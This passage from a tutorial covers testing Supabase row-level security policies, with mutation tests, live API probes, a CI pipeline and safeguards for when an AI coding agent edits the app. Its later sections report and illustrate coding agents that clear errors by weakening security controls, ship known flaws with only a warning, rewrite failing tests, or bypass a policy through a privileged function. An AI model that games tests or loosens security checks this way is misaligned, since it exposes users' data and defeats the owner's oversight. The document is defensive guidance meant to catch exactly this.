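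      and members.user_id = (select auth.uid())
  )
);

-- 4. Add a permissive policy for visitors
create policy "Mutant" on documents for select to anon using (true);

-- 5. Invert the workspace comparison in the read policy
alter policy "Members read their workspace's documents" on documents
using (
  exists (
    select 1 from members
    where members.workspace_id <> documents.workspace_id
      and members.user_id = (select auth.uid())
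  )
);

-- 6. Remove security_invoker from the view
alter view document_list reset (security_invoker);

-- 7. Widen the column grant to the whole table
grant update on documents to authenticated;

-- 8. Extend the read policy to all roles
alter policy "Members read their workspace's documents"
on documents to public;
```

Ada tries them on three suites. The smallest has five assertions, all for allowed actions. Cara reads her workspace's documents from the table and through the view, creates a document and edits one, and Ada deletes one. Both reads filter by `workspace_id`, as the app does. The next is the earlier file with 14 assertions.

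The full suite adds four assertions to that file. Ben reads `document_list` and must get only `ben-doc`. Two more check that a visitor has no user ID and reads nothing, after `grant select on documents, members to anon` has restored the read access that the old default gave. The last one needs a second workspace for Ada:

```sql
-- as postgres
insert into members (workspace_id, user_id, role) values
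  ('33333333-3333-3333-3333-333333333333',
   'aaaaaaaa-aaaa-aaaa-aaaa-aaaaaaaaaaaa', 'admin');

-- as Ada
select throws_ok(
  $$ update documents
     set workspace_id = '33333333-3333-3333-3333-333333333333'
     where body = 'ada-doc' $$,
  '42501',
  'permission denied for table documents',
  'Ada cannot move a document to her second workspace');
```

| Mutant | Allowed actions only | File of 14 | Full suite | Main failures in the full suite |
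|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. RLS off | Missed | Caught | Caught | Every refusal except the two that depend on a missing grant |
| 2. Read condition `true` | Missed | Caught | Caught | Reads by Cara, Ben and Dan |
| 3. No ownership check | Missed | Caught | Caught | Cara's document in Ada's name |
| 4. Policy for `anon` | Missed | Missed | Caught | The visitor's read with the grants restored |
| 5. Inverted comparison | Caught | Caught | Caught | Reads by Cara and Ben, Cara's edit, Ada's deletion |
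| 6. No `security_invoker` | Missed | Missed | Caught | Ben's read of the view |
| 7. Wider column grant | Missed | Missed | Caught | Ada's attempt to move a document |
| 8. Read policy for all roles | Missed | Missed | Missed | None |
| Score | 1 of 7 (14%) | 4 of 7 (57%) | 7 of 7 (100%) | |

The score leaves out the mutant that extends the read policy to all roles, because it changes nothing that a user could notice.

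The suite of allowed actions uses all four policies on `documents`, so pgrls would report them as fully covered. But the suite catches only the inverted comparison, which locks members out of their own documents. If Cara's two reads had no filter and had to return exactly the permitted rows, the suite would also catch disabled RLS, the `true` condition and the changed view. Checking for the exact rows is partly a negative test, because an extra row makes the check fail.

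#### Why a mutant survives

Xu and colleagues set out three conditions for a test to reveal a fault: the test must reach the faulty rule, the rule must give a different result from the correct one, and that difference must affect the final answer. Cara's filtered read meets the first two for `using (true)`, because the faulty policy lets `ben-doc` through. It doesn't meet the third, because the filter then removes `ben-doc` and the answer stays the same.

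The file of 14 tests doesn't catch the new policy for `anon` because that role lacks the necessary grant, so the database rejects the test visitor's query before the policy can take effect. On a hosted project with the old default grants, the same policy would let anyone read every document.

A tester who only edits existing policies would not create this mutant, because Postgres denies visitors access by default rather than through a policy. *Mutation Analysis for Security* (2013) includes a separate type of mutation for such defaults, alongside mutations that swap permission and prohibition or replace one role with another.

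The wider column grant shows why the test needs to check the error message as well as the code. Suppose the test had Cara try to move her document to Ben's workspace and accepted any 42501 error. Postgres normally rejects the move because she has no grant on `workspace_id`. The mutant gives her that grant, but the policies still block the move because she doesn't belong to Ben's workspace. Both errors have the code 42501, so the test would pass without detecting the wider grant.

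Running every rule once isn't enough in other policy languages either. Xu and colleagues report that tests chosen to cover each rule caught as few as 26% of the mutants for some XACML policies. A stricter method requires tests in which each part of a condition decides the outcome on its own. It caught between 97.7% and 100% of mutants in one set of experiments, but only 50% for some policies in later work. Ada's insert tests follow the stricter method, because Cara's forged document breaks only the ownership rule and Ben's planted document breaks only the membership rule.

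### A mutant that changes nothing

An equivalent mutant has different text from the original policy but gives the same results. For example, extending the read policy from `authenticated` to all roles makes it apply to visitors, but a visitor's `auth.uid()` is null, so the comparison with `members.user_id` is never true. The subquery finds no membership, and the visitor still gets no documents. pgrls, whose `verify` command uses a theorem prover, also treats a simple comparison such as `tenant_id = auth.uid()` as denying visitors access, whichever roles the policy names.

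The result depends on the rest of the condition. pgrls warns about this one:

```sql
using (auth.uid() is null or owner = auth.uid())
```

If the policy applies only to `authenticated`, it doesn't grant access to requests without a token. If it applies to all roles and `anon` has a grant, every visitor can read the whole table. The same mutation is harmless in Ada's policy but causes a serious leak in this one.

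A missing grant can also make an equivalent mutant look like a real one. If the visitor's test restores the grant on `documents` but not on `members`, the extended policy makes Postgres read `members` as `anon`, and the query fails with `permission denied for table members`. The script then reports the mutant as caught even though nobody gained access, so the full suite restores both grants.

For each surviving mutant, Ada should look for a user and a query that would get different results under the mutant and the original policy. If she finds one, she has the missing test. If she can't, the mutant is probably equivalent, and she can leave it out of the score and note why. Martin and Xie used an analysis tool to detect equivalent mutants, but it couldn't handle mutated conditions, and they found it more efficient just to run the tests. Ada may still want to keep `to authenticated`, because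 it protects her if somebody later carelessly adds an `or` to the condition.

### Tools for Postgres policies

No published tool seems to mutate Postgres policies and score a project's own tests. pgrls comes closest. Its `diff` command compares two versions of a schema and flags dangerous changes much like these mutants, including disabled RLS, an added permissive policy, a wider condition and wider roles. Its `verify` command tries to prove that visitors can't read any row, or that one tenant can't read another's rows, and gives an example row if it finds a leak. The tenant check needs a policy that compares a column directly with the user's identity. Ada's policy looks up memberships in another table, so `verify` would probably report it as unverified. Both commands examine the policies, so they don't show whether Ada's tests would fail if a policy were wrong.

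Perino's test generator has a different limitation because it reads the policies to decide what each role should be able to do. If Ada regenerated the tests after adding the mutant policy for `anon`, the visitor's expected result would change from "deny" to "allow". The tool's fuzzer is more useful here because it checks for cross-tenant access directly, by creating artificial tenants and trying to read and change one tenant's data as another. Munaf Khatri says his rlsautotest, which generates pgTAP tests and their data, never produces a false pass, but its expected results also come from the policies.

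### A perfect score with the wrong matrix

A score of 100% shows that the suite detects these seven departures from Ada's access matrix, but not that the matrix is right. Suppose she invites Cara, a contractor, to a workspace that contains salary letters. The matrix lets every member read every document, so Cara can read the letters, and the test that she can read Ada's documents passes. If somebody then corrected the policy to restrict each document to its owner and the workspace's admins, that test would fail even though the new policy was right.

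## Repeating the tests through the live API

The pgTAP suite runs on a local database that the CLI builds from Ada's migration files, but her customers use the hosted project. If someone turns off RLS on `documents` in the dashboard to fix an empty list, the migration files don't change and every test still passes.

### Finding differences in the hosted project

`supabase db pull` can find such a change because it compares the schemas and saves the differences as a new migration file, according to Supabase's *Local development workflow*. `supabase migration list` would miss it, because it compares only the migration histories, which an edit in the dashboard doesn't change. If Ada pulls the change, rebuilds her local database with `supabase db reset` and runs the pgTAP suite, she is testing the policies that her customers have. Adding `--linked` to the reset would erase the hosted database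 instead.

Ada should read the new file before she runs it. Supabase says the grants in these files are often noise and safe to delete if nobody has changed any permissions. She is trying to find out whether somebody has, so a line like `GRANT ALL ON TABLE public.invites TO anon` may be the most important one in the file.

The comparison can also miss some properties of views, so Ada should check `security_invoker` separately. It includes policies from the `storage` schema only if she requests that schema by name. It ignores changes to data, so it won't show that a storage bucket has been made public, because that setting is stored in a row of `storage.buckets`.

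Other settings are outside the database, such as whether strangers can sign up and which schemas the Data API exposes. A project can also have a pre-request function, which can refuse a Data API request before the main query runs. pgTAP tests don't call this function. Supabase's *Securing your API* warns that Storage and Realtime don't call it either, so a rule that exists only in this function doesn't protect files or live channels.

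### Looking for a secret key in the browser code

*Separate public and secret keys*, a programming lesson, suggests searching the built front end for `sb_secret` and `service_role`. The second search can find a variable name but will usually miss the older key itself, because that key is a JWT and the role inside it is encoded. Both older keys start with `eyJ`. Ada can decode one in the browser's console:

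```js
JSON.parse(atob('eyJ...'.split('.')[1])).role
```

If the result is `anon`, the key is public by design. If it is `service_role`, anyone who loads the page can bypass every policy. An app that ships the newer secret key tends to break visibly, because Supabase rejects that key in browsers. If Ada finds a `service_role` or secret key, she should remove it from the code and then replace it. She should also search the JavaScript that loads only after sign-in.

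### Two accounts and a client without a session

Ada should run the tests on a staging copy if she can, meaning a second Supabase project with the same migrations and settings but invented data. Some generators provide one, such as Draftbit, which creates separate projects for development, staging and production. Because staging can differ from production, she should repeat at least the read tests on the production project.

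She signs up two test accounts, one for herself and one for Ben. She has to use the sign-up form or Supabase Auth, because users inserted straight into `auth.users`, as in the pgTAP file, have no password and can't sign in. Each account creates a workspace containing one document with easily recognised text, such as `live-ada-7f3`. Before Ben's account creates its workspace, it has the same rights as Dan's, so she can run the read tests then too.

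The tests use the ordinary client library and the publishable key:

```js
import assert from 'node:assert/strict'
import { test } from 'node:test'
import { createClient } from '@supabase/supabase-js'

const { SUPABASE_URL, SUPABASE_KEY, ADA_PASSWORD,
        BEN_PASSWORD, ADA_DOC } = process.env
assert.match(SUPABASE_KEY, /^sb_publishable_/)

const connect = () => createClient(SUPABASE_URL, SUPABASE_KEY,
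  { auth: { persistSession: false } })

async function signIn(email, password) {
  const client = connect()
  const { error } = await client.auth.signInWithPassword({ email, password })
  assert.equal(error, null)
  return client
}

const visitor = connect()
const ada = await signIn('you+ada@example.com', ADA_PASSWORD)
const ben = await signIn('you+ben@example.com', BEN_PASSWORD)

const readAdasDocument = (client) =>
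  client.from('documents').select('body').eq('id', ADA_DOC)

test('Ada reads her document', async () => {
  const { data } = await readAdasDocument(ada)
  assert.deepEqual(data, [{ body: 'live-ada-7f3' }])
})

test('Ben reads his own document and no others', async () => {
  const { data } = await ben.from('documents').select('body')
  assert.deepEqual(data, [{ body: 'live-ben-7f3' }])
})

test('A visitor has no grant to read documents', async () => {
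  const { error } = await readAdasDocument(visitor)
  assert.equal(error?.code, '42501')
  assert.match(error.message, /permission denied for table documents/)
})
```

If the visitor gets an empty list, the last test fails even though the document is safe. The migration that revoked the visitor's grant probably never reached the hosted project, and Ada would want to know that.

The script stops if the project's address is missing. The sample client in Supabase's *Testing for Vibe Coders* falls back to a local address instead, so a test meant for the hosted project could run against the developer's own machine. HelpMeTest's *Testing Supabase* skips the sign-in and creates its own tokens with the local project's signing secret. This is quicker, but the tokens contain only the claims the tester thought of, and a real sign-in might add others.

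pgTAP already covers the full matrix, so Ada only needs to repeat the denied cells that would do the most harm. For Ben and the visitor, these are reading each table, creating a document in Ada's workspace and adding a row to `members`. She should also check that Ben can't change his own `plan`.

To repeat Palmer's retest of Linkable, she sends one request twice and leaves out the user's token the second time:

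```bash
curl -i "$SUPABASE_URL/rest/v1/documents?select=id,body" \
  -H "apikey: $SUPABASE_KEY" \
  -H "Authorization: Bearer $BEN_TOKEN"

curl -i "$SUPABASE_URL/rest/v1/documents?select=id,body" \
  -H "apikey: $SUPABASE_KEY"
```

The first request should return Ben's document, and the second should return an error or an empty list.

### What the replies mean

As in the pgTAP tests, a successful reply with an empty list needs a positive control. Ben's empty result is evidence of protection only if the same query returns Ada's document when she runs it.

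PostgREST's *Errors* lists the codes for the other replies:

| Status | Code in the reply | What happened | Does it show that access is closed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | None, with an empty list | No row passed the filter and the policies | Only if the row exists |
| 204 | None | An update or delete ran, perhaps on no rows | Only if the row is unchanged afterwards |
| 401 | PGRST301 or PGRST303 | PostgREST rejected the token | No, because the query never ran |
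| 401 | 42501 | Postgres refused a visitor | Yes, if the message fits |
| 403 | 42501 | Postgres refused a signed-in user | Yes, if the message fits |
| 404 | PGRST205 | PostgREST couldn't find the table | Only if the name is right |
| 406 | PGRST116 | The client asked for one row and got none or several | No |
| 409 | 23503 or 23505 | A foreign key or unique constraint stopped the write | No, because the policy had let the row through |

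A 401 can therefore come from an expired token or a real refusal, and a test that accepts any 401 will pass when Ben's session has expired. The test should check the error code to distinguish the two. If the code is 42501, it should also check the message, as in pgTAP, to distinguish a missing grant from a policy refusal.

A request refused because of a missing grant doesn't prove that the data is protected. Supabase's *Database API 42501 errors* explains that a request for all columns fails if the role lacks permission to read even one of them. Ben's request for `*` could therefore fail even though a request for only `body` would return that column for every document in the database. The tests should name the columns they request.

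The 406 reply usually comes from `.single()`, which requires the result to contain exactly one row. The call fails whether Ben can see no documents or 200, so a test that only checks for an error passes in both cases.

### Testing writes without causing damage

A write test is only harmless if the database refuses the write, and Ada doesn't know that yet. Each attempt should therefore target a row that belongs to one of her test accounts:

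```js
test('Ben cannot edit Ada\'s document', async () => {
  await ben.from('documents')
    .update({ body: 'changed' })
    .eq('id', ADA_DOC)

  const { data } = await readAdasDocument(ada)
  assert.deepEqual(data, [{ body: 'live-ada-7f3' }])
})
```

The last line also fails if Ada gets no document at all, so a deleted row can't pass for an unchanged one.

Without the filter on `id`, a faulty policy could let Ben's update overwrite every customer's documents. PostgREST's *Prefer Header* lists a `max-affected` option that limits how many rows an update can change. If Ada sends `Prefer: handling=strict, max-affected=1` with an update that would change more than one row, PostgREST cancels the update and returns an error.

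To test a forbidden insert, Ben tries to create a document in Ada's test workspace, where she can delete it if he succeeds. The code shouldn't add `.select()` to the insert, for the same reason that the pgTAP file leaves out RETURNING.

Supabase's JavaScript reference describes a `rollback()` modifier that runs a request and discards its changes. It only works if a PostgREST setting, off by default, is turned on. PostgREST ignores preferences it can't fulfil unless the client asks for strict handling, so the write might be saved. It isn't clear whether hosted Supabase projects turn the setting on. Ada can find out by inserting a throwaway document with `rollback()` and checking whether it is still there.

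These tests have no shared transaction to roll back, so they leave data behind, and Supabase suggests cleaning it up where necessary. The clean-up can use the secret key, as long as the tests don't.

### Server functions, files and live channels

An Edge Function can use a client with the secret key, which bypasses every policy. Supabase's *Securing Edge Functions* warns that a function that queries a shared table this way returns every user's rows unless it filters by the caller. Suppose Ada's app has a function that exports a workspace's documents. She calls it for her own workspace to check that it works, then signs in as Ben and requests the same workspace. She then repeats the request with only the publishable key.

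By default, Supabase checks the user's token before the function's code runs. Ben's valid token passes this check, so only the function can stop him from exporting Ada's documents. Supabase's documentation is inconsistent about whether the call with only an API key passes too. *Authorization headers* says the check doesn't accept API keys, while the page on API keys says it does, for compatibility, without authenticating the caller. Ada's test shows which description is correct for her function.

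According to Supabase's *Edge Function 401 error response*, a 401 with "Invalid JWT" or "Missing authorization header" comes from the platform, and the function never ran. That leaves the function's own checks untested, and they become the only protection if an agent later turns off the platform's check to get rid of a 401.

Payment functions need a different test. Stripe doesn't send a Supabase token, so the function has to accept requests from anyone and verify Stripe's signature. Ada can send the function an invented payment for Ben's test account without a valid signature. The function should return an error and leave Ben's `plan` unchanged. Linkable's forged payment went straight into a table, but a function that skips the signature check would allow much the same fraud.

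For storage, Ada uploads a marked file to her workspace's folder. She then tries to open it without a session at the address it would have in a public bucket, `/storage/v1/object/public/attachments/...`. If somebody has made the bucket public in the dashboard, the file downloads regardless of the policies. Next, she signs in as Ben and tries to download the file, create a signed URL for it and upload another file to the same folder. All three attempts should fail.

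For live messages, Ben tries to join the channel for Ada's workspace, first with `private: true` and then without it. Both attempts should fail, while Ada's private connection should work. The second attempt tests the "Allow public access" setting, which must be off for Supabase to enforce private channels.

### A short version for the browser

A maker who has only a browser and an app generator can still run the most important read tests. Draftbit's tutorial includes a check with a second user and calls it "an easy check to skip". A slightly stricter version takes perhaps a quarter of an hour:

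1. Sign up for the app with one account in an ordinary window and another in a private window. Create an item with an unusual word in each.
2. As the second user, look for the first user's word in every list and search box. Then open the address of the first user's item.
3. Still as the second user, open the browser's developer tools, select the Network tab and reload the page. Find a request whose address contains `/rest/v1/` followed by a table name.
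4. Copy that request as `fetch` code and paste it into the console. Replace everything after the question mark with `select=*`, run it and read the reply in the Network tab. It should contain nothing that the second user isn't meant to see.
5. Delete the `authorization` line from the code and run it again. The reply should now contain only what the app shows to people who haven't signed in.

The first two steps aren't enough, because the page may be filtering out data that the database would return to anyone. If the reply is a permission error, the maker should retry with the original column list instead of `*`.

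This version doesn't test writes, server functions, files or live channels. It also misses tables that the visited pages don't request, and differences in access between a workspace's members, admins and former members. A maker who finds nothing wrong has learned only that one outsider and one visitor can't read a few tables. Linkable would have failed the last step in May 2025.

### What outside scanners can find

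Commercial scanners automate part of this work. Supabase's *Aikido* page describes one that searches an app's published JavaScript for the anon key, lists the tables in `public` and tries to read and write each one with that key. It tests the deployed app, so it can find a table that somebody exposed through the dashboard, which pgTAP can't do. But it doesn't sign in, so it can't test whether Ben can read Ada's documents.

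| Question | pgTAP | Ada's live tests | Outside scanner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do the policies follow the matrix? | Yes, for every cell with a test | Only for the cells she repeats | No |
| Does the hosted project keep visitors out? | No | Yes, for the tables she tests | Yes, for the tables it finds |
| Does the hosted project keep Ben out of Ada's workspace? | No | Yes, for the tables she tests | Not without accounts |
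| Is there a secret key in the browser code? | No | Only if she searches for it | Perhaps, in the files it reaches |
| Should a readable table be public? | The matrix decides | The matrix decides | It can't tell |

Scanners can also raise false alarms, because some report any API key in a page's code as a leaked credential. That warning is urgent for a secret key but wrong for a publishable key or an old anon key, because the app must send one of these to the browser to work. An owner who responds by hiding or replacing the publishable or anon key may believe the problem is solved, but any table without RLS is still unprotected.

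A clean result can also mislead. If most of an app is behind a sign-in page, a scanner that starts from the homepage may never load the files that mention `invites` or `documents`. Supabase no longer allows anyone to download a list of all tables with the publishable key, so the scanner may have to rely on the table names it finds in the code. Ada should find out which tables the scanner tested. If it also attempts writes, she should find out how it undoes them and preferably run it on the staging copy.

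### Testing only with permission

These tests are for apps that the tester owns or has permission to test. A publishable key on someone else's site lets a browser use that site as intended, but doesn't authorize anyone to test the site for weaknesses. In many countries, reading other people's data without permission can be a crime even if no password protects it. A freelancer should get the client's written consent, including the name of the project and whether the tests may write to the database.

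Ada should be careful in her own app too, because her customers didn't agree to let her read their files. If a test on the production project returns real records, she can stop there and ask for a count instead:

```js
const { count, error, status } = await visitor
  .from('profiles')
  .select('id', { count: 'exact', head: true })
```

The reply gives the number of rows a visitor can see, but not the rows themselves. It has no body, so if the request fails, PostgREST puts the error code in the `Proxy-Status` header.

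## Keeping the tests in force while an AI agent changes the app

Suppose all of Ada's tests pass on Monday. On Tuesday she asks the agent for a new feature, and it adds a table and a function to the database and changes two policies. Monday's results no longer apply to the changed database, so the tests have to run again after every change, and the agent must not be able to weaken them.

### Why generated apps lack access rules

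For *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, Deng, Fan and Meng (2026) collected 9,041 open-source projects from GitHub in which Claude Code (Anthropic's coding agent) or Lovable had written at least 90% of the code. Of these, 984 were web apps running on the public internet, and the researchers picked 200 at random to audit.

Two coding agents audited every app, each using two sets of instructions. Another agent then sent harmless probes to the live sites to check which reported flaws were real. Two of the researchers checked the remaining 1,287 candidates by hand and accepted 1,186. At least one flaw turned up in 91% of the apps, and 64% had broken access control, meaning someone could see or do something they had no right to.

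The researchers also read the code, comments and commit history around each flaw to find its cause. They attributed 55.5% of the flaws to requirements that the user's request never stated. When Ada asked for a way to invite colleagues, she didn't say that strangers shouldn't be able to read the invites. Another 8.4% came from fixes that cleared an error by weakening a security control. In one app, an agent got around a Supabase login error by adding a second login route with the credentials written into the code.

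The 64% covers every kind of access-control fault, including missing checks in server code, and the researchers don't count RLS separately, so it isn't the share of apps with faulty RLS. The sample is limited to open-source projects, and AI found the candidates. Claude Code was one of the auditors, so it sometimes audited its own work. Two outside researchers independently audited 20 of the apps and found nothing new, which suggests the audit didn't miss much.

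The 55.5% figure is less certain than the others because repositories seldom contain the prompts used to build them. Deng and colleagues could identify an unsafe instruction only if the project had preserved it, so some of the flaws they attributed to an unstated requirement may have come from an unsafe instruction that wasn't saved.

### Does a better prompt help?

Deng and colleagues then tested whether 70 of the flaws would come back. They restored each project to its state before the flaw and asked an agent for the same feature again. They did this three times for each flaw under each of eight conditions, for a total of 1,680 runs.

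| Change from the baseline | Runs in which the flaw came back (of 210) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None: GPT-5.6-Terra and a short, non-expert request | 54 | 25.7% |
| Request for production-ready code | 23 | 11.0% |
| Security-hardening skill (written instructions that the agent loads) | 25 | 11.9% |
| Request for well-structured code | 48 | 22.9% |
| Request to review its own changes | 50 | 23.8% |
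| Stronger model | 55 | 26.2% |
| Weaker model | 83 | 39.5% |
| Detailed technical prompt | 96 | 45.7% |

An agent had already failed at every one of these tasks, so the rates don't apply to ordinary work. The comparison between conditions is more useful. Asking for production-ready code more than halved the rate and takes Ada only a few words, so she may as well do it. Asking the agent to review its own work barely helped. The detailed prompt did the most harm, apparently because agents followed its technical instructions literally and used less of their own judgment. That is a reason for Ada to describe who may do what and leave the implementation to the agent.

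No condition removed the problem. For flaws that originally came from a careless fix, each of the two best conditions lowered the rate from 13 of 27 runs to 7 of 27. In 22% of the combinations of flaw and condition, three identical runs didn't all end the same way, so an agent that handled a request safely once may not do so again.

In 90 of the 434 runs that reintroduced a flaw (20.7%), the agent recognised the risk but shipped the flaw anyway, often with a warning or a code comment instead of a fix.

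Andročec (2026), in *Vibe Coding and Web Application Security*, got a similar result from a much smaller experiment. He had Claude Code generate six apps twice, once from a plain description and once with a list of security requirements added. The plain versions had 51 confirmed flaws. The versions with security requirements had 24, none of them serious. With six apps and one run for each version, chance could account for some of the difference. Every automated scanner missed the worst flaw, which he found only by testing by hand.

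### How agents handle RLS

Supabase has tested agents on its own product, and Rodrigues (2026) reports in *AI Agents Know About Supabase. They Don't Always Use It Right* that they kept skipping RLS policies and creating views that bypass RLS. Four models attempted six tasks each, scoring between 42% and 71% unaided and between 67% and 88% with access to Supabase's tools and a skill of about 100 lines. Every model set `security_invoker` correctly once it had the skill, so the models knew how to use the option but not when to use it.

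Newer models do better. Supabase (2026) published a larger benchmark on 31 July whose tasks include repairing a broken RLS policy. Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 passed every task in its "Build" group without any agent skill, although agents got a second attempt if the first failed.

An agent that has to repair a policy already knows that access is the issue. *Are Supabase docs agent-friendly?* (Limonczenko and Richers, 2026) tested a situation closer to Ada's. The prompt described a to-do app with shared lists and a public weather dashboard, asked for "database access rules", and linked to Supabase's RLS guide, but didn't mention RLS or security. In the first runs, the `anon` role could still insert, update, delete and truncate on all six tables.

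They call this alarming, which may be too strong. Those were default grants that the agent had failed to revoke, and if RLS was on, the policies could still have blocked everything except truncation. They don't report whether a visitor could change any data. The agents also wrote no tests. Adding advice about tests to the guide didn't help, because the agents skipped that part of the page. The agents wrote tests only after Supabase moved the examples next to the policy code that an agent would copy.

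### A pipeline that runs on every change

A pipeline is a script that a code-hosting service runs whenever the code changes. This one is for GitHub. The `test` job follows the example in Supabase's testing guide, and the `release` job is an addition:

```yaml
# .github/workflows/database.yml
name: Database
on:
  pull_request:
  push:
    branches: [main]

jobs:
  test:
    runs-on: ubuntu-latest
    steps:
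      - uses: actions/checkout@v4
      - uses: supabase/setup-cli@v1
      - run: supabase start     # builds a new database from the migrations
      - run: supabase test db

  release:
    needs: test
    if: github.ref == 'refs/heads/main'
    runs-on: ubuntu-latest
    environment: production
    env:
      SUPABASE_ACCESS_TOKEN: ${{ secrets.SUPABASE_ACCESS_TOKEN }}
      SUPABASE_DB_PASSWORD: ${{ secrets.SUPABASE_DB_PASSWORD }}
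    steps:
      - uses: actions/checkout@v4
      - uses: supabase/setup-cli@v1
      - run: supabase link --project-ref ${{ vars.PROJECT_REF }}
      - run: supabase db push --remote
```

The agent works on a branch, a separate copy of the code, and opens a pull request to propose merging it into `main`. GitHub then builds the database from the migration files on an empty machine and runs the pgTAP suite. After a merge it runs the suite again, and `needs: test` stops the release if any test fails. The `--remote` in the last line is for version 3 of the CLI.

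This arrangement works only if every change to the hosted database goes through the pipeline. Rodrigues recommends letting agents change a development database directly and writing a migration once the design has settled, and he strongly discourages connecting them to production. Any change the agent leaves out of the migration then never reaches Ada's customers. Some app generators write straight to the hosted project, but Ada can connect such a generator to a second project and release from there. If she can't, a nightly test run will still find a leak, but only after the data has been exposed.

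The suite also needs to notice tables that nobody has thought about. pgTAP can compare the schema with a fixed list:

```sql
select tables_are('public',
  array['documents', 'invites', 'members', 'profiles'],
  'Every table is in the access matrix');

select views_are('public',
  array['document_list', 'member_emails'],
  'Every view is in the access matrix');

select functions_are('public',
  array['accept_invite', 'search_documents'],
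  'Every function is in the access matrix');
```

If the agent adds a `comments` table, the first test fails, even if the table has RLS and sensible policies. Ada should add `comments` to the list only when she also adds a row to the matrix and tests for that row, because listing a table doesn't test access to it.

### Tests that the agent can't change

An agent can make a failing test pass by correcting the policy or by editing the test. *Testing with Coding Agents* (2026) cites earlier reports of agents that changed the expected values or deleted the test. Its own comparison of agents' and developers' pull requests couldn't show whether agents weaken tests more often than developers do.

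Ada needs to protect the tests either way. Agents edit tests routinely, so a weakened test is easy to miss. According to *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026), 23% of agents' commits add or change test files, compared with 13% of other commits.

Hartman (2026), in *Introducing Consort*, distinguishes three ways to hold an agent to a rule: persuasion, such as an instruction not to touch the tests; a detailed plan, after which the agent builds unsupervised; and a control that the agent can't edit. His own system, Consort, locks the tests while the agent works on a task, so the agent can't weaken them, and a program runs them against a copy of the database to determine whether they pass. Hartman, who works for the database company Databricks, hypothesizes that this produces better code but hasn't tested it yet.

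On GitHub, Ada can get most of this protection from a file named `CODEOWNERS`:

```
/.github/               @ada
/supabase/tests/        @ada
/supabase/config.toml   @ada
/supabase/functions/    @ada
```

She then sets a rule for `main` that requires a pull request, a passing `test` job and the code owner's approval. The agent can propose a change to these files, but it can't merge one by itself. The access matrix belongs in the tests folder, where the same rule covers it.

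The first line of the file matters because GitHub runs the version of the pipeline on the agent's branch. The agent could rewrite the `test` job so that it always succeeds, but the pull request would include a change to `.github`, and Ada would have to approve it. She should also restrict the `production` environment to `main`, so that a rewritten pipeline on another branch can't read the database password. The agent needs its own GitHub account without administrator rights. If it used Ada's, it could switch the rule off, and GitHub wouldn't let her approve pull requests opened in her own name.

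### An agent meets a permission error

Ada wants to prepare a welcome document for Cara that Cara will own. She asks the agent to let admins create documents for other members. It adds a menu for choosing the owner, tries it out and gets error 42501, `new row violates row-level security policy for table "documents"`, because the policy requires every new document to belong to its creator. The agent writes a migration that removes the requirement:

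```diff
 with check (
-  owner_id = (select auth.uid())
-  and exists (
+  exists (
     select 1 from members
```

The menu now works, and only admins can see it. But Cara can send the same request without the menu and create a document in Ada's name. The pipeline reports two failures:

```
# Failed test 4: "Cara cannot create a document in Ada's name"
#       caught: no exception
#       wanted: 42501
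# Failed test 14: "Only the permitted changes took effect"
```

The agent could make both tests pass by changing `throws_ok` to `lives_ok` in test 4 and adding `forged` to the expected rows in test 14. In a review, these edits would look like ordinary upkeep for a new feature. They would be partly justified, because Ada's request does change a rule. Her matrix says admins may create documents only in their own name.

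The decision therefore has to come before the code. Ada changes her own cell for creating documents from "Own" to "For any member of the workspace" and leaves Cara's at "Own". Test 4 follows from Cara's cell, so it stays as it is. The agent drops its migration and adds a narrower policy beside the original one:

```sql
create policy "Admins create documents for members"
on documents for insert
to authenticated
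with check (
  workspace_id in (select private.admin_workspace_ids())
  and exists (
    select 1 from members
    where members.workspace_id = documents.workspace_id
      and members.user_id = documents.owner_id
  )
);
```

The new cell needs two tests of its own, in a new file with the same users and rows:

```sql
-- as Ada
select lives_ok(
  $$ insert into documents (workspace_id, owner_id, body) values
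     ('11111111-1111-1111-1111-111111111111',
      'cccccccc-cccc-cccc-cccc-cccccccccccc', 'welcome') $$,
  'Ada creates a document for Cara');

select throws_ok(
  $$ insert into documents (workspace_id, owner_id, body) values
     ('11111111-1111-1111-1111-111111111111',
      'bbbbbbbb-bbbb-bbbb-bbbb-bbbbbbbbbbbb', 'misfiled') $$,
  '42501',
  'new row violates row-level security policy for table "documents"',
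  'Ada cannot create a document for Ben, who is not a member');
```

An agent that can't loosen the policy may bypass it. It could write a `SECURITY DEFINER` function that inserts the document. Every test on the table would still pass, but `functions_are` would fail because the function isn't on the list. pgTAP can't detect an Edge Function that does the same with the secret key, which is why `CODEOWNERS` includes the functions folder.

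People also introduce vulnerabilities when they fix bugs. *Does Fixing Break Security?* (2026), a paper on using AI to repair server configurations, cites a study of 78 such vulnerabilities at Mozilla.

### Letting an agent write the tests

Writing 60 or more tests by hand is dull, and agents are good at it if somebody else has decided the expected results. *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, found that agents mostly test what code should do and rarely test what it should not do or what should stay unchanged. Most tests in an access suite check what should not happen or change. A matrix of expected results helps agents cover these cases because every "No" in it requires a test.

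Agents added mocks, which are stand-ins for real components, in 36% of the commits in which they changed tests, compared with 26% for other authors, according to *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* An RLS test that mocks the database would be worthless, because Postgres enforces the policies.

The agent that writes the tests should see the matrix and the table definitions but not the policies. *Reparo* (Mostofa, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar separation, in which one model writes an access policy from a project's code and documentation and a different model writes test cases from the same material. Reviewers checked 390 of the test cases, taking 30 to 60 seconds on each, and judged 91.5% to 96.9% of them correct, depending on the policy language.

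The policies were written in Cedar, OpenFGA and Rego, so the rates may not apply to RLS. If they do, between two and five of 60 expected results would be wrong, and checking all 60 would take Ada an hour at most. Many of the policies' rules also had no test. Mostofa and colleagues warn that both models can make the same mistake because they read the same material. Ada lowers that risk by confirming the matrix.

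Some generators don't maintain this separation. The system in *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* adjusts its tests of permitted actions until they satisfy the generated rule, so those tests can't reveal a rule that is too strict. But Ada could borrow another of its checks. If the original text contains a phrase like "their own records", an ordinary program confirms that the generated rule has an ownership condition. For `documents`, her pipeline could require each "Own" cell to have a policy that mentions `auth.uid()`.

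The tool rls-scope uses AI to write tests for Supabase policies. Its documentation, copied on Ecosyste.ms, warns that the tests may be wrong. Running them against the mutants shows whether the tests can fail.

### Can a non-expert review the matrix?

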